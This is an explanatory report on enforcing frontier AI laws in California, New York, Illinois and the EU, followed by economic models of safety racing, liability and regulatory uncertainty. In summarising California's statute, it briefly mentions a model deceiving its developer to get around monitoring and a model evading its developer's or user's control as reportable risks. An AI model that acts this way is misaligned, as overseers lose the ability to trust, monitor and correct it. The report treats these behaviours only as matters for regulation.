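# Enforcing Rules on Frontier AI: Innovation Cost or Check on Unaccountable Power

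## The rules in force, who enforces them and what is disputed

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it is new. California's statute has applied since January 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026, and statutes in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. People disagree about how firmly officials should use these powers. Critics say enforcement slows useful technology and favours large firms. Supporters say it is one of the few outside checks on companies whose decisions affect people who have no say in them.

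### Frontier models and compute thresholds

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written instructions. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts text or completes tasks well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so lawmakers treat stealing them as a safety matter. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can write, program and analyse documents, and other businesses build products on it.

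The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *Toward a Federal Framework* that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, technical expertise and ability to raise money needed to build frontier models. These firms include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Legislators have mostly decided which models a law covers by setting a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. They measure computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The three American state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take a supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second a little over three years. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the first.

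The European Union sets lower thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, may qualify as a "general-purpose AI model" if its training exceeds 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and imposes heavier duties. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

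A threshold of this kind is practical because a developer can work out before training starts whether the rule will apply, but it is a rough proxy for danger. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26, and many of them far less. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, along with scores from Anthropic's in-house version of a capability index. OpenAI's o3, which is not on Epoch's list, scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

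A developer owes California no transparency report for a model below the statute's threshold, however capable the model is. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the statute's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model directly.

### California, New York and Illinois

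California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law centers on catastrophic risk, which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

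Some duties apply to every frontier developer, while others apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

- A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, its plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks. The plan has to cover capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company.
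- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
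- Large developers must send the same office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.
- No frontier developer may punish staff who work on these risks for disclosing a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Whistleblowers, however, can sue over retaliation themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

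The Act's duties are narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company could owe California no incident report for a theft that has not yet harmed anyone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Act does not require outside testing or give the state power to approve or block a release.

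Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. Many online summaries still quote the earlier bill.

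Much of the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law word for word, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates a supervisory office within the Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The final text omits the whistleblower protections in an early version.

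Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, includes an audit requirement that has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although an earlier text of the bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred the two from holding a financial interest in each other and barred any fee that depended on the result.

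Three states can in practice set rules for the whole country. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Developers rarely build separate models for different states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard. Congress has several bills before it but has passed none, and a federal law could override the state laws.

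### The European Union

The EU's broader AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These risks go beyond the American list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

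Because the Act states these duties broadly, a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and Meta has not. A company that does not sign must still meet the legal duties and can expect more questions about how it does so. The Code calls for outside evaluators, but a provider can skip them if the model resembles one already considered safe or if the provider cannot find qualified experts.

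The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Recent amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but did not change the August 2026 enforcement date.

| Law | In force | Enforcer | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
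| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois Act | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
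| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Promises, paper rules and enforced duties

Companies and governments often describe all of this as "commitments", which blurs a distinction that matters a great deal for the evidence.

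A company faces no legal consequences for breaking a voluntary promise. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks and to assess and reduce severe risks. On an outside scorecard cited by CSIS, Anthropic received a B– for keeping these commitments, and the other leading developers received a C or worse. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes current US federal safeguards as largely voluntary and led by industry.

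A rule exists only on paper when it binds the company but no official can act on a breach, or none does. The EU's duties were in this position from August 2025 to August 2026, when the AI Office could talk to developers but not compel them. Part of California's law is in this position now. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers.

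A duty counts as enforced only if an official can find out about a breach and impose a consequence the company would rather avoid. California has developers write their own frameworks instead of setting a safety standard itself. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer fails to follow its framework, which makes the promises in it binding. The weakness is that a vague framework is harder to breach than a demanding one, and a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

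Detecting violations is the harder part of enforcement. Under the California and New York laws, officials depend largely on what developers report and what staff disclose. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is a real gain, but such an audit tests whether the company obeyed the Act and its own framework, not whether the framework was good enough.

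### From request to recall

The EU has the fullest set of enforcement powers, and they escalate in steps. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) goes through them article by article.

1. The AI Office talks to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice.
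2. It sends a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. It can ask for technical documentation, training-data summaries and reports on the model.
3. It evaluates the model itself, if the documents do not settle the matter or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code.
4. It orders the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. An order to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that has raised, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 93*, "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The developer can offer commitments at this stage, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
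5. It restricts the model's availability in the EU, or has the developer withdraw or recall it.

Companies can be fined before enforcement reaches the top of the ladder. Refusing an information request is enough on its own, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes, and the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters. The maximum fine, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also reports, is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

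The state laws provide far fewer enforcement steps. None of the three lets officials test a model or order its withdrawal, and the main sanction is a lawsuit for a penalty. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and it is negligible for the largest developers unless violations multiply. New York comes closest to controlling access to the market, since it forbids large developers to operate without a disclosure statement. But the specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so a developer has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit than from the penalty.

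### The two claims

Critics use the term "regulatory friction" for any time, money or uncertainty that a rule adds to building and releasing a model. Part of this friction is compliance cost, what a firm spends to meet a rule beyond what it would have spent anyway.

They can accept that frontier AI carries risks and still make this case. California's own legislature found that the technology could bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. If that is right, delay also harms people, though they are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom an earlier treatment would have saved. The work of complying also grows with each state that legislates. The same event may have to be reported within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, and each new state can add its own definition or audit. President Trump's executive order of December 2025,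 as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". The rules may also do little for safety. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, he said he was worried that a law aimed at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures on training compute make that objection stronger now than it was in 2024.

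Supporters of enforcement argue that frontier developers hold unaccountable power, meaning that they can greatly affect people without having to answer to them or to anyone acting for them. A developer decides which dangers to test for, what result is acceptable and when to release a model, and it profits from the release. Competition is a weak check because, although an unhappy customer can change supplier, a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been a customer. Some of the riskiest use also happens inside the company, before the public knows that a model exists. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped to draft the EU's Code of Practice, says companies should not "grade their own homework". A 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale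 risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Some firms may have tested more than they disclosed, but supporters object that outsiders have no way to tell.

A rule can slow innovation and still be a check worth having. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs the industry and its customers $50 million a year, including the value of delayed products, and that it guards only against an incident that would cause $1 billion of damage. The rule would cover its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of that incident by five percentage points, but not if it lowered the chance by only one. Neither side can settle the dispute by proving its own claim, because the answer depends on how the rule's cost compares with the harm it prevents. This calculation also leaves out any value people place on holding powerful companies accountable, which is hard to convert into dollars. Both sides can be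 wrong about the same rule if it costs little and has no effect.

### Four questions that evidence can address

The cost of the law should be measured against what developers would have done without it. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, counting a firm's whole safety budget as compliance cost would produce far too high an estimate. Lawyers and paperwork are still only part of the cost, which also includes delay and the products that a firm decides not to attempt.

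Developers with less than $500 million in revenue are spared the most expensive duties, so the complaint that regulation crushes start-ups is weaker for them than for companies just above that threshold. An audit takes a much larger share of income from a company with $600 million in revenue than from Google. The EU's rules cover more firms because they have lower thresholds and no comparable revenue test. Some costs may also pass to businesses that build on frontier models, and to users through longer waits or higher prices.

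A published framework is weak evidence that enforcement changes what developers do, because it shows only that a company has written a document. Better evidence would be that a company ran a test, strengthened a safeguard or held back a release because an official could act. Such effects are difficult to isolate. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice, so a company can comply in full without changing anything.

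An official with power over a handful of firms can misuse it or decline to use it. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, and no member of the public can step in if the Attorney General does nothing. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so voters will see only anonymised totals. In Brussels, the same institution writes the guidelines, designates models, evaluates them and imposes the fines. An enforcer can also be too weak. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a report that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. An office that cannot run its own tests has to rely on the expertise of the companies it supervises, which is one path to regulatory capture, where firms shape their regulator to their own advantage. New York and Illinois will cover their running costs by charging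 the large developers, which spares taxpayers but gives those developers a reason to argue about the size of the budget.

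## Economic models of regulation, innovation and safety

Much of the economic argument about AI rules is theoretical. An economist describes a few firms in equations, assumes that each pursues its own profit and works out what they would do under different rules. The answers depend so heavily on the assumptions that economists who made slightly different ones have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of rule.

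### Harm to outsiders

The basic case for regulation rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can spend $10 million on a test that lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. The test prevents $20 million of expected harm, twice its cost. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test saves it an expected $4 million, so skipping the test is more profitable. It would run the test only if it bore more than half the damage. A regulator can require the test, tax the risk or make the developer liable for the whole loss.

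The argument is stronger for harms to a developer's customers than for harms to other people. Rude or unreliable answers drive away paying customers, so a developer has good reason to fix them without being required to. It has much less reason to protect people who are not its customers.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that early inventors make later breakthroughs possible without sharing in the profits, so private firms tend to do too little research. A rule that discourages dangerous work may also discourage work that would have helped other inventors. Regulators must weigh these effects while knowing less about the technology than the firms do. The EU's first proposal for its AI Act, published in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages and did not contain the words "large language model".

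Bryan and Teodoridis generally prefer liability after harm occurs, and would reserve advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a similar view using a model of two competing technologies, in which liability often works better than advance restrictions. But a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the prospect of a much larger loss deters it no more than bankruptcy would. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accepts that no court could enforce liability after an existential disaster, although he expects the prospect of liability to deter some reckless releases. The case for advance rules is therefore strongest for the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws cover.

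### When rivals cut safety to win

A developer that ignores harm to outsiders might still take care to avoid a disaster that would ruin it too, but competition can make it less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives an early and simple account of how this happens.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. If it works, it is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e ("enmity") measures how much a team minds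 a rival's success.

Consider a team that is thinking of trimming its safety level, s, by a small amount, when no team yet knows how capable anyone is. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, the top of the range of possible capabilities. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. On the other side, the team would have won one race in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those races it now runs a greater risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

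s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60% for five.

Every team cuts safety by the same amount, so none improves its odds of winning. In the first two-team case, each team has a 50% chance of winning and its AI then has a 50% chance of working, which gives an expected payoff of 0.25. A rule that forced both teams to take full safety precautions would double that payoff without changing either team's chance of winning. A rule that applied to only one team would mostly help the other to win, so this argument depends heavily on whether a law reaches foreign rivals, including Chinese ones.

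The result depends on the assumption that safety work disadvantages a team only by letting rivals get ahead, so the work has no downside once every team has to do it. Critics of regulation have good reason to reject this assumption, because safety work can also delay products that people want.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Putting more resources into safety delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push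 AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

If that is right, a costly rule that drives smaller developers out of the race could reduce the danger. Critics consider that outcome harmful because it leaves the market to a few large companies. Restricting access to computing power could reduce safety, since firms in a market with few competitors may put part of any extra resources into it. A company that asks for regulation may sincerely want relief from the pressure to cut corners, although it may also hope to keep competitors out.

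Laboratory evidence gives the race mechanism some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race and adjusted their choices to what their opponent had just done. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This makes similar behaviour by AI developers more plausible, although the players, unlike developers, had no board, customers or regulator to answer to.

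### Can rivals restrain each other?

Some races slow down without government intervention. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate regardless of how fast the firms go. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety knowledge can support, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

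When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either pattern can last, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. A regulator might then achieve a lot with a modest rule that changed those expectations. Faster safety research and more patient firms also make restraint more likely. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so they could keep racing even when the risk is far too high for everyone else.

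Fudenberg and Koh differ from Armstrong and colleagues on whether disclosure increases risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from one in two to two in three if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a team with a close rival takes more risks to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy is the danger, because a firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a product can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a shared restraint more tempting.

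The difference arises because teams in the older model choose once and can never react, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Real developers also watch each other, so the newer model seems closer to the frontier industry. That does not mean every disclosure rule helps. California's large developers send their summaries of risks from internal use to a state office, where rivals cannot see them. Those summaries would support mutual restraint only if officials acted on them or published some of their content.

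### Waiting for harms to appear

Rules can also slow the spread of a technology after it has been developed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when this is worthwhile. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. The damage grows with the technology's power, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

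Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the numerical example, the probability that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. In the least dangerous sectors in the example, a disaster would cancel out everything the new technology produces. The chance of being trapped in a given year is 20% (the technology is disastrous) times 5% (the disaster comes this year) times 50% (the sector cannot switch back), or 0.5%. A trapped sector loses what it would have produced with the old technology from then on, which is worth 50 years of current output at the growth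 and discount rates that Acemoglu and Lensman use. The expected loss is therefore a quarter of a year's output, so at the outset the new technology would have to be 25% more productive to justify the switch. The required productivity gain falls with each year without a disaster and is higher in more dangerous sectors.

If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. Adoption is slower in the second case because faster growth also makes the damage grow faster, and a few years' delay gives up little when the benefits stretch far into the future. This result holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the new technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

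Private firms switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on AI use slows all firms without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt AI while high-risk sectors wait, can do better.

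This argument supports the EU's postponed requirements for high-risk uses more directly than it supports a California-style law on developers. It also depends on the basic model's convenient assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If harms come to light only through use, society learns very little from a general delay, and trying the technology in a few sectors is better than keeping it out of all of them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this. They also note that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse, so an effective safety rule could be a reason to let a technology spread sooner.

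### Weak rules on downstream firms

A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the system, and the downstream firm adds to that. A safer product earns more, but each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it contributes, so it is expensive for one firm to provide all the safety.

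In their simplest example, the developer and the downstream firm split revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver at least 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, knowing that its partner must make up the difference. The downstream firm then contributes the full 0.49, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the downstream firm is left with about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business.

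That drop is tiny, but the same equations can produce larger ones. A legal minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38, because the developer still does slightly better by leaving everything to its partner. A minimum above 0.5 cannot reduce safety, since it requires more than the firms would have delivered without it.

Rules on both firms can leave everyone better off. If the developer must bring the product's safety to 0.5 and the downstream firm must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A voluntary bargain would not hold without the law to make the downstream firm's promise credible, because that firm would gain by doing less than it had promised once the developer had done its share.

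*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several downstream firms that compete with each other and bargain with the developer over fees. In this model, a legal minimum for safety does not backfire as it can in Laufer and colleagues' model. A minimum below what the downstream firms would choose anyway changes nothing, and one above it never reduces total investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost function and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters as well. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix their revenue shares first, so the developer can cut safety without losing its share. In Tsoy's, the developer invests before it negotiates, and a less safe system earns lower fees.

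In Tsoy's account, strict rules do reduce the developer's profits, which may slow adoption or push the developer out of the market. His analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice but leaves out catastrophic risk, so it cannot show whether reducing the harms the frontier laws address would justify these drawbacks.

The warning about downstream rules counts against the suggestion that governments should leave frontier developers alone and regulate only the uses of AI. It does not apply to the American state laws, which bind the developer. In another example from Laufer and colleagues, regulating only the developer raised safety slightly, and regulating both sides raised it more.

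### Rules that prompt or redirect innovation

The Porter hypothesis holds that regulation can make firms more inventive. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in the early 1990s that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to find cleaner and cheaper ways of working. Economists usually distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one.

Under the weak version, a rule prompts innovation of some kind. If a law requires developers to monitor their systems for misuse, and one of them invents a better monitoring tool to comply, that confirms the weak version, even if the company would have made more money without the law. Under the strong version, the innovation more than repays the cost of the rule. If complying costs $10 million a year, the new tool would have to bring in more than that, perhaps by attracting banks and hospitals that had thought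 the product too risky.

Economists have long objected to the strong version on the grounds that a company that could make money from a better tool should not need a law to make it build one. Defenders reply that managers overlook opportunities, particularly when they have never had to measure the problem. The race and supply-chain models suggest another answer, which does not assume carelessness. A firm may know that everyone would profit from safer products and still hold back because it cannot trust the others to do their part. A common rule can then raise profits across the industry by giving each firm reason to expect that the others will comply. This mechanism gives no reason to expect a gain from a rule that binds only one company.

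A rule can also change the direction of research without changing the amount. Suppose a rule leads a developer with 100 researchers to move 15 of them from making its systems more capable to making them harder to misuse. The developer gives up whatever those 15 would otherwise have discovered in exchange for what they discover in their new work. Because developers undervalue protection for outsiders, some shift of this kind should benefit society. Comparing patent counts or research budgets before and after a law would not detect it.

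Officials may choose the direction of innovation badly, as Bryan and Teodoridis illustrate with nuclear power. Engineers in the 1950s were working on dozens of reactor designs, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured those designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate the world, though contemporaries did not regard them as the most promising for either efficiency or safety. Alternatives such as molten-salt reactors made little progress for decades.

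They see a similar risk in AI. A limit on model size, meant to prevent danger, could block larger models that turn out to be easier to understand and control. Gans adds that it can even make sense to put more resources into a technology with known harms, because its benefits are also known, while an untested alternative may prove both dangerous and useless. These arguments apply most strongly to laws that prescribe a method, and less to California's law, which lets developers write their own safety frameworks.

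### The option to wait

A company may delay an investment because it does not know what the rules will be, even if it expects them to be mild on average. Suppose an AI project costs 100 and will be worth 180 under a light rule or 90 under a strict one. The two rules are equally likely, and the company will find out in a year which one applies.

Investing now gives an average value of 135, or 35 after the cost. If the company waits, it will invest only under the light rule, where it gains 80. That makes an average gain of 40 next year, worth about 36.4 today at a discount rate of 10%. This is more than 35, so the company waits. Waiting lets it avoid the loss of 10 under the strict rule, which slightly outweighs the cost of receiving its profit a year later.

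Now suppose the rule is certain to make the project worth 120. Investing now yields 20 and waiting yields about 18.2, so the company invests at once. Uncertainty delayed the investment even though the average payoff was higher.

| Situation | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 or 90, at even odds | 135 − 100 = 35 | 40 ÷ 1.1 = 36.4 | Wait |
| 120 for certain | 120 − 100 = 20 | 20 ÷ 1.1 = 18.2 | Invest |
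| 135 for certain | 135 − 100 = 35 | 35 ÷ 1.1 = 31.8 | Invest |
| 180 or 90, with a 4% chance that a rival takes the opportunity during the wait | 35 | 96% of 36.4 = 34.9 | Invest |

Under the certain 120, the company invests sooner, but the project is worth 20 to it instead of 36.4. The third row tests the effect of uncertainty more fairly because it removes only the uncertainty and keeps the average at 135. A government that wants early investment therefore gains something by settling its rules, whether or not it also relaxes them. Unclear guidance, unpredictable enforcement and the possibility that Congress will override state laws can each create this uncertainty.

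Waiting makes sense only if the company cannot get its money back. If it could resell its chips and recover 95 under the strict rule instead of 90, investing now would be worth 37.5 and the company would not wait. The opportunity must also still be available after the delay. In the last row, a 4% chance of losing the project to a rival is enough to reverse the decision.

For frontier developers, that last condition may matter most. Tan observes that standard theory predicts delay when the outlook is very uncertain, but that the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. He also argues that if a rival is going to release a dangerous system anyway, holding back does not protect a company from a catastrophe that would hit every competitor. The company would suffer the same harm from the catastrophe whether or not it held back, so the prospect of a larger one does not make it more cautious.

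Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion, that a high enough risk does produce restraint, because in their model a leader that pauses makes a disaster less likely. The outcome depends on whether rivals would respond to one company's caution or overtake it. Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs directly. Making whoever releases the dangerous system liable means that the cost no longer falls equally on everyone, and sharing the winner's profits makes coming first less valuable.

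Regulatory uncertainty is therefore more likely to delay a hospital software company with no close competitor than a leading laboratory in a tight race. Studies of real firms would be needed to show whether uncertain rules have slowed investment.

### From mechanisms to magnitudes

Economic models are good at identifying which conditions matter. Disclosure helps if rivals respond to restraint, uncertainty delays investments that firms cannot undo, and firms underspend on safety when harm falls on outsiders. The models are much worse at showing how large these effects are, because the numbers have to come from outside the models.

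*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents one of the most detailed models. In it, three laboratories divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A common limit on research, set to maximise the laboratories' own joint payoff, extends this to 69 months and reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Requiring each laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, reduces the probability only to about 54%.

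The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan takes them from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts the strength of competition until the laboratories race at the assumed speed. If he starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, the share of the gap that he attributes to competition falls from 65% to 44%. Below about 12%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed speed. His calculation also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting more than four extra years, so it cannot show whether the delay would be worthwhile. If his figures were reliable, they would be a serious criticism of the present laws, which cover safety work and disclosure but not the pace of research.

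Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, bases the value of safety spending on what people will pay to avoid danger. He values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's average output. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations. The case depends on the spending being effective, so it does not justify a costly rule that prevents no harm.

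Whether a policy helps or harms can depend on costs. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study policies that strengthen price competition among firms that adapt AI models. Lower prices help consumers but give those firms less reason to invest in quality. The policies benefit consumers overall only when computing or data preparation is expensive, so a policy that works today could stop working as computing becomes cheaper. They examine consumer welfare rather than safety, but a safety rule that affects profit margins could also stop working as costs change.

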